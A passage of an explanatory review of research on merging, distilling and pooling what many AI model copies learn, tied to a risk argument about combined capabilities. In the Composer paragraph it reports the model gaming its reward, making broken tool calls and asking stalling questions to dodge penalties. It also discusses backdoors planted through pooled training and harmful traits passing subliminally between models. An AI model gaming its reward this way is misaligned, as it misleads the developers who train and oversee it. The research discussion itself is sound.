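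To find out which tasks clash, the researchers merged all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5 forks with 3 billion weights. None of the four measures of weight conflict they tested, such as the share of weights that the forks moved in opposite directions, correlated significantly with the damage from merging. They also ran each fork on 40 examples, five from each task, and compared the forks' internal representations of the text in the last layer. The distance between two forks' representations predicted the damage for every merging method except DARE. When the researchers replaced a badly matched task in one Mistral group, the worst loss fell from 70.8% to less than 20%.

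They also offer a theorem that if two forks' representations are a distance Δ apart, any merged model's representation must be at least Δ/2 from one of them, just as anyone must be at least five miles from one of two towns that are ten miles apart. This limits how closely one model can match both forks' representations, but a model can represent a text differently and still answer correctly. The theorem also assumes that every mixture of the forks has a low training loss, which is hard to reconcile with the collapses the theorem is meant to explain.

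The findings of Cao and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues can both be true. If every weight change became ten times larger, all four of Cao and colleagues' conflict measures would stay the same, because they are ratios or angles, but Lee and colleagues' score would grow tenfold. Both teams found that the direction of weight changes is a poor predictor of collapse, and only Lee and colleagues tested the size of the changes. Larger weight changes also tend to alter a model's representations more, so the distance between representations may partly measure the size of the weight changes.

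The two teams also define failure differently. Lee and colleagues count a merge that just returns the base as harmless, but Cao and colleagues can count it as a severe failure because the forks' skills are gone. Neither team tested the other's best predictor on its own merges, which would be the obvious way to check whether the two measures detect the same thing.

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, provides evidence of a more causal kind. He fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on six tasks and looked at how pairs of task vectors changed its internal values. For each pair he calculated

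interaction = *h*(both) − *h*(A only) − *h*(B only) + *h*(neither)

where *h* stands for the internal values with the named task vectors added. The result is the part of the merge's effect that appears only when both vectors are present. Zhu then removed this interaction from merged models that had collapsed, at two model sizes, and none of them recovered. The effects that each vector has on its own were enough to break the model once they were added together.

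If that holds more widely, the size of each fork's change matters more than any clash between forks. This agrees with the better predictor in Lee and colleagues' data. Zhu also found that measures of internal representations ranked merging methods correctly, which supports Cao and colleagues' choice of what to measure. Zhu's paper is a single-author preprint that tests small adapters on a few models.

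### Adding more forks

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested how results change as the number of forks grows. They trained forks of Qwen2.5 models on nine subjects, five of them branches of maths and the others code, physics, chemistry and biology. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. The researchers then built 10,866 merged models from different combinations of forks and measured their loss across the subjects. The average results closely followed the formula

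loss = *L* + *A* / (*k* + *b*)

where *k* is the number of forks and *L*, *A* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. *L* is the floor that the loss approaches as *k* grows. Five forks typically achieved 85% of the improvement between one fork and nine, and six achieved 90%. Those percentages imply that *b* is about 0.7. If the formula continued to hold, even an unlimited number of further forks would then add only about a fifth as much improvement as the first nine.

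The formula makes sense if merging works like sampling. The average of a few randomly chosen task vectors may be far from the average of all possible ones, but it gets closer as the sample grows, with variance proportional to 1/*k*. Wang and colleagues show that the floor depends on that overall average. Each new fork therefore makes the merged model more typical of the whole group. A lesson that only one fork learned hardly affects the merged model, and this dilution can get worse even as the loss keeps falling.

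A single fork is also easy to improve on when the test includes eight subjects it never studied. All the example solutions came from one model, DeepSeek-R1, so the forks may have learned a common way of reasoning, which averaging would largely preserve. The formula is good evidence that merging many forks can be safe, but weaker evidence that a merged model accumulates their separate knowledge.

Yadav and colleagues ran 384 merges, each combining two to eight forks of Google's PaLM-2, with models of 1 to 64 billion weights. Larger models were easier to merge, and more of their forks could be combined. Forks of a version already trained to follow instructions merged better than forks of the plain model. On kinds of task that no fork had trained on, merges of eight large forks often beat a single model trained on all eight tasks together. This gives some support to premise 5, since merging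 gave the model an ability that training on the combined data produced less well. But the new tasks were ordinary language exercises, such as choosing the right ending for a sentence, which are far from a capability that no human group has.

Larger models did not merge better in every experiment. When Cao and colleagues averaged eight forks of each of three Qwen2.5 models, the merged models scored 14%, 17% and 19% lower than the forks, with the largest model dropping the most. Without the pronoun task, the drop was about 9% to 10% at each size. Wang and colleagues base their claim that larger models are easier to merge partly on their lower loss after merging, but larger models predict text better even without merging. They also found that the differences between merging methods shrank to about 2% with eight forks of a 32-billion-weight model, so the choice of method may matter less at larger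 scales.

### Forks made by unconnected people

In most of these experiments, one team made all the forks with the same recipe. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) used forks that other people had published. For each of four Llama and Qwen models, they took 12 forks with different purposes and merged between 2 and 12 of them, trying 15 random selections for each number below 12. For TIES, they chose to keep the largest 10% of changes and add the result at a tenth of full strength, so even a change that survived trimming and won the vote unopposed would shrink to 10% of its original size.

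Most of Lee and colleagues' merges also used public forks, including six of the seven destructive merges. Five of those six involved a version of the heavily trained Qwen2.5-Coder. Lee and colleagues also calculated the score for 28 public pairs that included no code specialist, without merging them, and all 28 were below half the threshold. Merging forks from unconnected developers therefore doesn't seem to be a problem in itself. One merge combined a Llama fork trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 with Tulu 3, a general-purpose fork by another developer, and scored 62.6%, compared with 59.3% for their base.

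A merge of six public forks, for maths, code, finance, Thai, safety and role-play, scored 68.0%, against 68.1% for the base. But the researchers averaged the six task vectors and added only a sixth of that average to the base, so the merge included less than 3% of each fork's change. A merge that weak could hardly do much harm or pass on much of what any one fork had learned.

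## Forgetting, and why new knowledge merges worst

Suppose a company merges a hospital fork and a law-firm fork of its model every night. The model could lose knowledge in three ways. The hospital fork may get worse at French, which the base knew well, because the medical training changed weights that French depended on. The merged model may lack something the hospital fork learned, such as how to treat a rare disease. And if that knowledge survives the first merge, a hundred more nights of training and merging may gradually erase it.

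Researchers call the severe loss of old skills, such as the model's French, *catastrophic forgetting*. The risk argument depends more on whether merging preserves the new lesson about the rare disease, because a merged model that keeps its French but loses that lesson has gained nothing from the hospital.

### Which facts survive a merge

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, tested whether single facts survive merging. They gave Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, 1,931 general-knowledge questions with eight possible answers each. It answered 1,107 correctly. For each of the 824 it got wrong, they trained a separate adapter on text from the relevant Wikipedia page. They kept only the 639 adapters with which the model then chose the right answer.

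They merged each adapter with 50 others chosen at random, asked its question again, and repeated this five or ten times with new partners. An adapter's *mergeability score* is the share of these merges in which the model still answered correctly. The scores differed from what chance alone would produce, with some facts repeatedly retained and others repeatedly lost. With ten partners instead of 50, fewer facts were lost every time.

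The best predictor was how close the base had been to the right answer before any training. The researchers measured this as a gap:

gap = probability of the base's favourite answer − probability of the correct answer

Facts with a small gap survived more often, possibly because a smaller shift is enough when the base nearly knows the fact already. Suppose an adapter shifts the balance by 50 percentage points towards the correct answer, and merging keeps a tenth of that effect. The remaining 5 points are enough if the base preferred a wrong answer by 2 points, but not if it preferred one by 30. Training had also raised the correct answer's probability more for the facts that merged well.

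The size of an adapter's weight changes predicted almost nothing, with a rank correlation of 0.10 (1 would be a perfect match). This need not contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that size separated harmless merges from destructive ones. Rahamim and colleagues trained all their adapters on the same part of a single layer with the same settings, so the sizes hardly varied. Facts with perfect scores survived about equally well whether their partners had high or low scores.

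Facts that survived every merge did not fit the pattern on one measure, the rank of the correct answer among the eight options. The researchers found similar results with a Qwen model of the same size, and when they trained all of its weights instead of an adapter. But the link with base knowledge disappeared when they merged the Qwen adapters by plain averaging. They suggest this is because averaging left few facts with intermediate scores.

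### The same test on whole tasks

The second experiment used Mistral-7B and a public collection of adapters for language tasks. Rahamim and colleagues chose the 81 tasks on which an adapter reached at least 99% accuracy. They merged each adapter with ten others, repeated this five times, and scored the adapter by the merged models' average accuracy on its task. Adapters scored higher when the base model already did their task well. The lowest-scoring adapters had also changed the weights more, averaging 1.15 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for the rest.

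This is weaker evidence than the experiment on single facts. Imagine that merging erased every adapter's lesson and simply returned the base. A task on which the base scored 90% would get a mergeability score of 0.9, and a task on which it scored 10% would get 0.1. Scores would match base knowledge perfectly, although nothing had survived. A better measure would be the share of the improvement that remains:

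share kept = (merged accuracy − base accuracy) / (fork accuracy − base accuracy)

The experiment on single facts largely avoids this problem because the base had answered every question wrongly.

Rahamim and colleagues also tried a remedy that gives more weight to adapters for tasks the base does badly. If *a*ᵢ is the base's accuracy on task *i*, the adapter's weight in the average is proportional to exp((1 − *a*ᵢ)/τ), where τ controls how strongly the weights differ. For example, if two adapters are merged with τ = 0.5, and the base scores 20% on the first task and 90% on the second, the first adapter gets about 80% of the weight and the second about 20%. In a test on four tasks, the merged model kept more of what the adapters had learned on the two tasks the base did badly, and lost little or nothing on the other two. But the weights always add up to one, so if every fork has learned something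 the base knew nothing about, their adapters all get equal weight and the method becomes plain averaging.

### What this means for premise 4

The copies in the risk argument would be most valuable when they learned things the base did not know, such as a company's unpublished results or a technique that one instance discovered. *Will it Merge?* suggests that merging preserves this kind of knowledge worst. Lessons merge well when the base had almost learned them already. Rahamim and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, who found that merged models usually keep what all the forks learned and tend to lose what only one fork learned, a pattern that dilution would also produce.

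The evidence is limited to models with 3 to 7 billion weights, and most of the forks were small adapters. For the single facts, the model only had to pick the right answer from a list, which is easier than recalling it. The link between what the base model already knew and what survived merging is also only a correlation. Well-known subjects might have clearer Wikipedia pages, for example, and clearer pages might produce better adapters. A stronger test would be to train the base model lightly on half of a set of new facts, then check whether adapters for that half merge better.

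### Forgetting under reinforcement learning

Copies could learn on the job in two main ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate answers that someone supplies. In *reinforcement learning*, it tries its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Cursor updates its coding model with reinforcement learning.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning make a model forget. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on maths, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. They made dozens of forks with different settings so they could compare forks equally good at the new task. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning left these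 older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them substantially, most of all after training on maths.

To find out why, the researchers built a small image network that had to judge whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. It could answer with any digit of the right kind, so an image of a 4 had five correct answers. Suppose the network starts with these probabilities:

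| Answer to an image of a 4 | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitating labels that always say "2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 60% | 75% | 0% |
| "2" | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| "3" (wrong) | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Both trained networks are always right, but the one trained by reinforcement learning stays closer to the original. *KL divergence* is a standard measure of this distance:

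KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(*y*) · log[new(*y*) / old(*y*)]

The sum over all possible answers *y* is 0.22 for the network trained by reinforcement learning and 1.61 for the imitator. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning reaches the correct solution with the smallest divergence from the starting point.

In the digit experiment, the divergence on the new task, measured in the opposite direction (from old to new), accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models it accounted for 71%. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in the digit experiment. Supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the answers a model learns from seem to matter more than the training method.

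This helps copies that learn on the job, but it supports the risk argument only in part, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes gives. If the base model would never guess a hospital's unpublished finding, there is no correct answer to reward. Reinforcement learning causes the least forgetting, but it is best suited to abilities the base already has in some form, which are also the ones that merge best in *Will it Merge?*.

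### Merging forks trained by reinforcement learning

A fork that remembers what the base knew could still lose what it learned itself when it is merged. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two training methods on this point in *Enough is as good as a feast*. They trained forks of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on five tasks and merged them in pairs. The table shows the forks' scores before merging and their average scores after merging with TIES.

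| Task | Supervised fine-tuning: fork → merged | Reinforcement learning: fork → merged |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 61.9 → 56.8 | 64.6 → 63.3 |
| Code | 60.5 → 58.0 | 65.6 → 64.3 |
| Following instructions | 63.9 → 47.5 | 90.0 → 90.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2 → 35.8 | 85.2 → 64.6 |
| Ranking documents | 52.8 → 51.3 | 55.7 → 53.1 |
| Average | 65.1 → 49.9 | 72.2 → 67.1 |

The supervised forks lost 23% of their average score, and the forks trained by reinforcement learning lost 7%. (Ren and colleagues give 19% for the supervised forks, but they calculate it from an average of 61.5, which does not match their five scores.) The reinforcement learning forks lost 17% with plain averaging, so they still needed a suitable merging method.

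The size of the weight changes probably explains much of the difference. In maths, supervised fine-tuning moved the weights by 6.5 on the researchers' measure, and reinforcement learning moved them by 0.78. One reason is that reinforcement learning makes smaller updates as the model gets more answers right. It scales each update by how much better or worse an answer did than expected, which supervised fine-tuning does not do. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and the model is right with probability *p*, the average size of that difference is at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This limit is 0.5 when the model is right half the time and about 0.1 when it is right 99% of the time.

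Ren and colleagues also partly credit learning from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested that idea for forgetting and found that a method that ignored wrong answers preserved old abilities about as well. They did not test merging, so both groups could be right.

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, merged three public forks of a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, trained by reinforcement learning, one each for coding, tool use and long texts. If several forks changed a weight, their method averages the changes. If only one fork did, it keeps that change in full and enlarges it slightly, which avoids dilution. The merged model averaged 66.6 on twelve tests, compared with 57.8 for the best single fork. That comparison favours merging, because eight of the tests were outside each fork's own field. Within the forks' own fields, the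 merged model led by much less, scoring 42.8 to 40.7 in coding, 77.1 to 73.6 in tool use and 79.7 to 78.9 on long texts. Still, it kept all three forks' skills with no loss on average, which is among the best evidence for premise 4.

The method relies on forks changing different weights, and the coding fork had changed only 3.2% of its weights. Shenfeld and colleagues think such low figures come from rounding. Their training software stored numbers with few digits, so very small changes were lost. When they stored more digits, the forks performed identically but had changes throughout the network. Yuan and colleagues' merge still worked, but the changes might overlap much more in forks stored with more digits.

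*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) compared merging with training one model on everything. McClendon trained one adapter on easy tasks in a set of simulated phone and computer apps, another on harder tasks and a third on both. On 168 new tasks, the base model completed 6.6%, and the trained and merged models all completed between 12% and 16%. The differences among the trained and merged models were not statistically significant, but that range is only about 20 to 27 tasks, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The two specialists had also learned easier and harder versions of the same kind of work, so neither had much unusual knowledge to lose.

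### Many rounds of merging

Most of these researchers merged their forks once. Copies that learned on the job would merge repeatedly, so small losses could add up. If each round erased 1% of what remained of an old lesson, about 74% of the lesson would be left after 30 rounds and less than 3% after 365.

The large training runs that merged every 30 steps had some protection against forgetting, because their workers all drew on the same mixture of text and could relearn in one round what had faded in the last. A hospital might see a rare disease only once in ten years, so a copy that forgot what it learned from one case might not get another chance for years.

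One possible remedy is to average each fork with its base. Baumann and colleagues did this by keeping only a fraction λ of each change, which helped after long runs on one subject. Song and Zheng trace the broader idea to a 2018 method that averages snapshots from a single training run and often improves results on new data.

Over many rounds, it matters which base the developer averages towards. Baumann and colleagues averaged towards the latest model, θ, which weakens only the newest change, Δ. Averaging towards the original model, θ₀, gives

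θ₀ + λ(θ + Δ − θ₀)

and weakens everything the model has learned since release. A lesson from the first round would then have λ^*r* of its strength after *r* rounds, or 35% after ten rounds with λ = 0.9. Averaging towards the latest model avoids this decay, but it protects old lessons by teaching new ones less thoroughly, and later changes can still overwrite the same weights.

The remedy also depends on the models between a fork and its base working, but those between Qwen2.5 and its heavily trained Coder version did not work.

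### Using two forks' skills on one problem

Premise 5 requires the merged model to use the forks' skills together, as well as keep them. Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) report a positive case in *LoRA Soups*. They trained one adapter for the 7-billion-weight Llama on maths problems and another on computer code. They then tested the merged model on school maths problems with very large numbers, which it had to solve by writing a short program. Their merging method uses a small sample of both adapters' training data to learn how much of each adapter to use in each layer. On these problems, it beat other merging methods by 43% on average and beat a single adapter trained on the combined data by 12%.

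*Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference* (2025) describes a similar test. The maths adapter solved 11.8% of the problems and the code adapter solved 8.0%, while the best merged model solved 15.7%. The maths adapter produced invalid code 562 times and the merged model 201 times, so the code adapter seems to have improved the merged model's ability to write valid code. The merging method mattered, since a TIES merge solved only 10.6%, less than the maths adapter alone.

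In *Position*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) object that these problems differ from ordinary school maths mainly in the size of the numbers. They designed a harder test with invented facts. One adapter learned who is married to whom (e.g. Narik's spouse is Frosk), and another learned where people were born (e.g. Frosk was born in Mumbai). The combined model then had to work out where Narik's spouse was born.

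It almost always failed. With only those two adapters, accuracy stayed below 10% for six models with 3 to 70 billion weights, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for a simplified one-layer network. Each adapter pushes the output towards its own answer, so adding them blends "Frosk" and "Mumbai" instead of feeding the first adapter's answer into the second.

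The failure also occurred without merging. When the researchers trained a single adapter on both sets of facts about invented people and places, it scored 0% on the combined questions with five of the models and 3% with the largest. A developer who trained on pooled data could therefore have the same problem.

Practice at combining facts helped a lot. The table gives the range across the six models when both adapters also learned from examples about other people.

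| Additional examples | Accuracy on the combined questions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% to 8.8% |
| Combined questions with only the final answer | 1.0% to 11.8% |
| Combined questions with the reasoning written out | 73.5% to 95.1% |
| The same, but for only one of the two adapters | 8.8% to 35.3% |
| Written-out reasoning about partly different relationships, such as where someone's spouse studies | 43.1% to 92.2% |

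The last row is the most encouraging for premise 5, because the adapters did not need training on the exact combination. But the successes came from a method that adjusts the mix of adapters for each input instead of merging them into one fixed set of weights. Fixed averaging generally did worse in these tests. It also did badly when two adapters trained on simpler maths problems were merged and the model was tested on more complex ones. A Qwen model specialised in maths solved 68% of the complex problems before the merge and 34% after it. The adapters had been trained on solutions in ordinary language, which may have made the model less likely to use code as it normally did.

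A program could get around the failure on invented facts by sending the model two queries, first for who Narik's spouse is and then for where Frosk was born. But someone would have to know that those were the right queries. Sotala and Valpola's joined economist and physicist would notice such a connection unprompted, an advantage that a model lacks if it has to be led from one fact to the other.

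## Pooling experience without merging weights

Premise 4 requires that someone can combine what the instances learn into one model, but it doesn't specify how. A developer could train one central model on records of the instances' experiences, train one model to imitate several forks, or have the instances leave notes for one another. None of these methods averages or adds the weights of separate forks. The problems with merging weights therefore refute premise 4 only if the alternatives fail too.

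### Training one model on everyone's experience

In *pooled training*, instances send their experience to a central model, the developer trains that model on it, and every instance receives the new weights. The defender of composability in the LessWrong exchange thought this was a better picture of the future than millions of separate fine-tunes that somehow combine. In the defender's version, millions of instances do their ordinary work. When an instance occasionally meets something new or difficult, it sends a few kilobytes of text about it to a central cluster of a few thousand processors. The cluster trains on these hard cases continually, and the instances download the latest weight changes in the background. All but a few instances are at most hours out of date.

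The amount of data is manageable. If a million instances each sent four kilobytes a day, the cluster would receive four gigabytes, or roughly a billion tokens. Cursor already collects more than that in each update cycle for Composer.

Pooled training doesn't need a shared base, because only one model learns and there are no forks to align. The training text could come from instances of a different model. A shared base matters only if instances download the update as a file of weight *changes*, which is useful only to an instance that has the old weights. Any other instance could download the whole model.

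Composer is the clearest example of pooled training in a product. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported a test comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on real users. With the retrained model, users kept its edits 2.28% more often, sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often and waited 10.3% less time for responses. These gains are modest and measure general usefulness, so they don't show whether Composer learned any particular fact from any particular user.

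Rare lessons may be hard to learn this way because pooled training dilutes them too. Jackson and colleagues say that their training signal is noisy and that they need large batches of data to make progress. Something that only one user could teach would be a tiny part of such a batch. But a developer who has the original record can pick out a rare case and train on it many times, which is much harder when the lesson exists only as a change to a fork's weights.

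Pooling also creates a security problem. Patel asks how a developer would stop users from planting a *backdoor*, a hidden malicious behaviour, in a model that learns from all of them. Each update would spread the backdoor to every instance along with the useful lessons.

### Whether a model can learn from its own output

Much of the experience that instances send back would be text they wrote themselves. In an online discussion, one commenter imagined a million instances of a future Claude model each gathering a week of experience, and Anthropic training the next model on it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this would lead to lasting progress.

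Byrnes first considered a model that trains on everything it writes, and expected its output to become narrower and no smarter. Another commenter replied that this depends on how the developer samples the text. If the model picks each token with exactly the probability it assigns to that token, then training on enough of its output changes nothing, because the model is already the best possible predictor of its own text. Byrnes agreed, but said the output would still narrow if the sampling favoured likely tokens. The model learns nothing new about the world with either sampling method.

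Byrnes's main doubt concerns a better method, in which the model thinks for a long time and the developer trains it only on the conclusions. He thought this might work a little. But he expected the model to get dumber in the long run, because some conclusions would be wrong, training would lock them in, and the model would build further mistakes on them.

One reply was that instances doing real work would also get information from outside, for example by running experiments or having people review their results. A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 40% of the time, and the developer trains it on the answers that pass some check. If the model learns to reproduce the mixture that passes, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

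(share of correct answers that pass) / (share of wrong answers that pass)

| Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Accuracy after 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 86% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% | 36% | 10% |

The model improves quickly with a good check, but is slowly ruined if the check even slightly favours wrong answers. So the disagreement is largely about how often instances can get reliable feedback.

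Cursor has had both kinds of check. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example in which it called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples didn't count against it. Later, it began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed both problems and changed the reward.

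Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so attempts to exploit the reward show up as problems that engineers can fix. That is plausible in programming, where they say Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Byrnes's objection applies more strongly to work such as long-term planning, where it may take years to find out whether the advice was good.

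### Training one model to imitate several specialists

Developers can also combine forks by *distillation*, training one model (the student) to imitate others (its teachers). *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* relays researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that AI agents might do jobs and then bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would distil it in batches. AI companies already do something similar with specialist models they train in-house.

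Xiaomi did this for MiMo-V2-Flash, a language model with 309 billion weights. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the company first fine-tuned a general model on example answers, then used reinforcement learning to make specialists in areas such as maths, coding and web search. Finally, it combined them by *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own answers and the specialist for that subject scores each token:

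score = log(teacher's probability for the token / student's probability)

If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher gives it 80%, the score is about 0.47 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 10%, the score is −1.61 and training makes it less likely. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | Student before | Best specialist | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
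| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Using tools in conversation (Tau2-Bench) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Difficult web searches (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

Xiaomi reported seven tests on which a teacher initially outscored the student. The student finished ahead of the best teacher on five of them, though usually by less than a point. In web search, it closed only about a third of the gap, and its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

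Xiaomi says it chose this method over merging weights because merging often improves one ability while weakening another. The table compares the student with its teachers, not with a merged model, so it doesn't test that explanation. But the student kept most of what several forks had learned, which is what premise 4 requires.

Other developers have made the same choice. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for DeepSeek-V4. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists, including ones for coding, search and safety. Each training example goes to only one teacher, so adding teachers doesn't increase the computing needed for scoring. That would help a company with hundreds of forks, although it would have to store them all and choose which one scores each example.

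The Solar report also explains why the student should write the answers itself. A student that only imitates its teachers' text gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes, and one early mistake can lead to others. However, distillation doesn't remove all conflict between specialists. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model made in a similar way, says that combining many specialised skills in one set of weights always reduces performance slightly, partly because the skills interfere with each other.

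On-policy distillation doesn't require a shared base. The teacher and student need to split text into the same tokens, but they can have different weights and even different sizes. A company could use it to pass lessons from a small model's forks to a large model, which averaging can't do. Still, developers often train the specialists from one common model, as Xiaomi did, so the reported successes are little evidence of how well the method works without a shared base.

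Like reinforcement learning, it may also be poor at teaching completely new facts, because the student has to write an answer before the teacher can score it. This problem can remain even when developers have the teacher compare probabilities for every possible token, including those the student didn't choose. Suppose a hospital fork gives the right diagnosis a 90% probability, and the student gives it one in a million. With the usual measure, the KL divergence from the teacher to the student's own answers, the push towards the right diagnosis would be over 50,000 times weaker than if the student imitated the hospital fork's text.

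A developer could do both by first training the student on text from the forks and then letting it practise. Xiaomi did roughly this, with specialised models writing the answers used in the first stage. The company also suggests training new specialists from the finished student and repeating the process, which would give the forks a new shared base each cycle.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

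A shared base can let distillation pass on more than a developer intends. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tuned a student model on that output. The training data never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal.

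Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning*. They found it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and with a Qwen model, but not when the teacher and student had different base models.

A model with two weights shows how training on number lists could pass on a liking for cats. Suppose the model's liking for cats is *w*₁ + *w*₂, its output on number lists is *w*₁, and both weights start at 0. Training a teacher to like cats raises both weights to 0.1, so its liking for cats becomes 0.2. A student with the same base then learns to match only the teacher's number output, which raises *w*₁ to 0.1. The student's liking for cats is then 0.1, half of the teacher's, although it never trained on anything about cats. If the student had a different base, its liking for cats might depend on other weights, and copying the numbers would not affect it.

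Cloud and colleagues proved a general version for a single small training step. Let Δ be the teacher's weight change, and let *J* be a table of how strongly each output on the number lists responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A small step that brings the student's outputs closer changes its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's change is

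Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

In the example, the overlap is 0.1² = 0.01. A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against what the teacher learned, whatever data it trains on. The proof needs a shared base because Δ and *J* must describe the same starting weights.

The theorem gives the direction of the student's change but not its size, which could be zero. It also covers only one small training step. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to training with LoRA adapters, so the effect may be less common when developers train all of a model's weights.

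Subliminal learning is weak evidence for premise 4, because a liking for cats is not a useful skill. It matters more as a danger. If one fork developed a harmful tendency, training other copies on its output might spread the tendency, even if the developer had first removed every visible sign of it from the data.

### Notes, memory files and messages

Instances can also share lessons as text, without training. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, argues that notes and long contexts can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. When a model finishes a task, it writes short memories that stay in every later instance's context and detailed documentation that later instances can look up.

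In the essay's example, a model has a context of a million tokens and needs half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories about each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then, the developer may have released a new model that can compress these memories.

That works for one instance, but if 1,000 instances shared their memories, each adding them at the same rate, they would fill half a million tokens in 72 minutes. They would have to put almost everything in the documentation, and each instance would need to find the right page at the right time. An instance can't notice a connection between two lessons if it doesn't know to look them up.

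But an instance with the relevant notes in its context may combine facts more easily than a merged model could. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, models with merged adapters could rarely work out where Narik's spouse was born. An instance whose notes give the spouse's name and birthplace can read one fact and then the other.

Models don't need a common base to share what they learn as text. A completely new release can read its predecessor's notes, whereas an old fork's task vector might be useless to it. Models differ in how well they use notes. In the essay, Claude ignored an irrelevant note, while Kimi K2.5 kept finding ways to mention it. The essay suggests rewarding a model for writing notes that help later instances do better, but doesn't test this.

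Patel uses saxophone students to illustrate the limits of notes. He argues that no matter how many students are in line, nothing they write could let the next one play well on her first try. Office work can require similar skills. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* mentions a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looks like one. A note can record how a particular lab prepares its slides, but it may not teach anyone to tell macrophages from lookalikes.

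*Prosaic Continual Learning* partly agrees with Patel. It suggests that notes can give a model the information it needs for a job, but that real gains in intelligence have to wait for the next model. The disagreement is therefore about how much of a job consists of information that someone can write down. Patel's objection also applies only to sharing text alone. If the developer trains a central model on records of the students' practice, the skill can enter that model's weights.

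### Merging compared with training on the same data

A developer that can collect all of its copies' experience could either train one model on everything or train separate forks and merge them. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining skills in a Qwen model with 30 billion weights that works with images and text. Five specialist models covered science and maths, general questions about images, reading documents, operating computer screens, and the understanding of physical spaces that a robot would need. The table shows average scores across the five areas.

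| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base | 58.1 |
| Base fine-tuned on data from many areas | 65.9 |
| Base after 50 steps of distillation from the specialists | 66.5 |
| Plain merge of the five specialists | 67.6 |
| Base after 200 steps of distillation | 67.7 |
| Fine-tuned model after 50 steps of distillation | 69.0 |
| Merge after 50 steps of distillation | 69.8 |
| Best specialist in each area | 70.9 |

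Without any further training, the merge beat the model fine-tuned on pooled data. But the comparison wasn't fair, because the specialists had been through reinforcement learning and the pooled model had not. Two of the specialists had also started from models trained on data from many areas, so the merge already had some of the benefits of pooling.

The best result came from merging first and then distilling for 50 steps, which closed 92% of the gap between the base and the best specialists. In the robot-related area, the final model scored 57.1, compared with 56.0 for the specialist trained for that area. Other specialists were better at some of the area's tests. The merge kept part of their advantage, and distillation then added more of what the robot specialist knew. This is modest evidence for premise 5, since the combined model did better in that area than any of the separate ones.

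Merging did less well in some of the other studies that Chang and colleagues cite. In one study of text specialists, a plain merge closed less than half of the gap to the teachers. In another study, of video specialists, distillation beat averaging.

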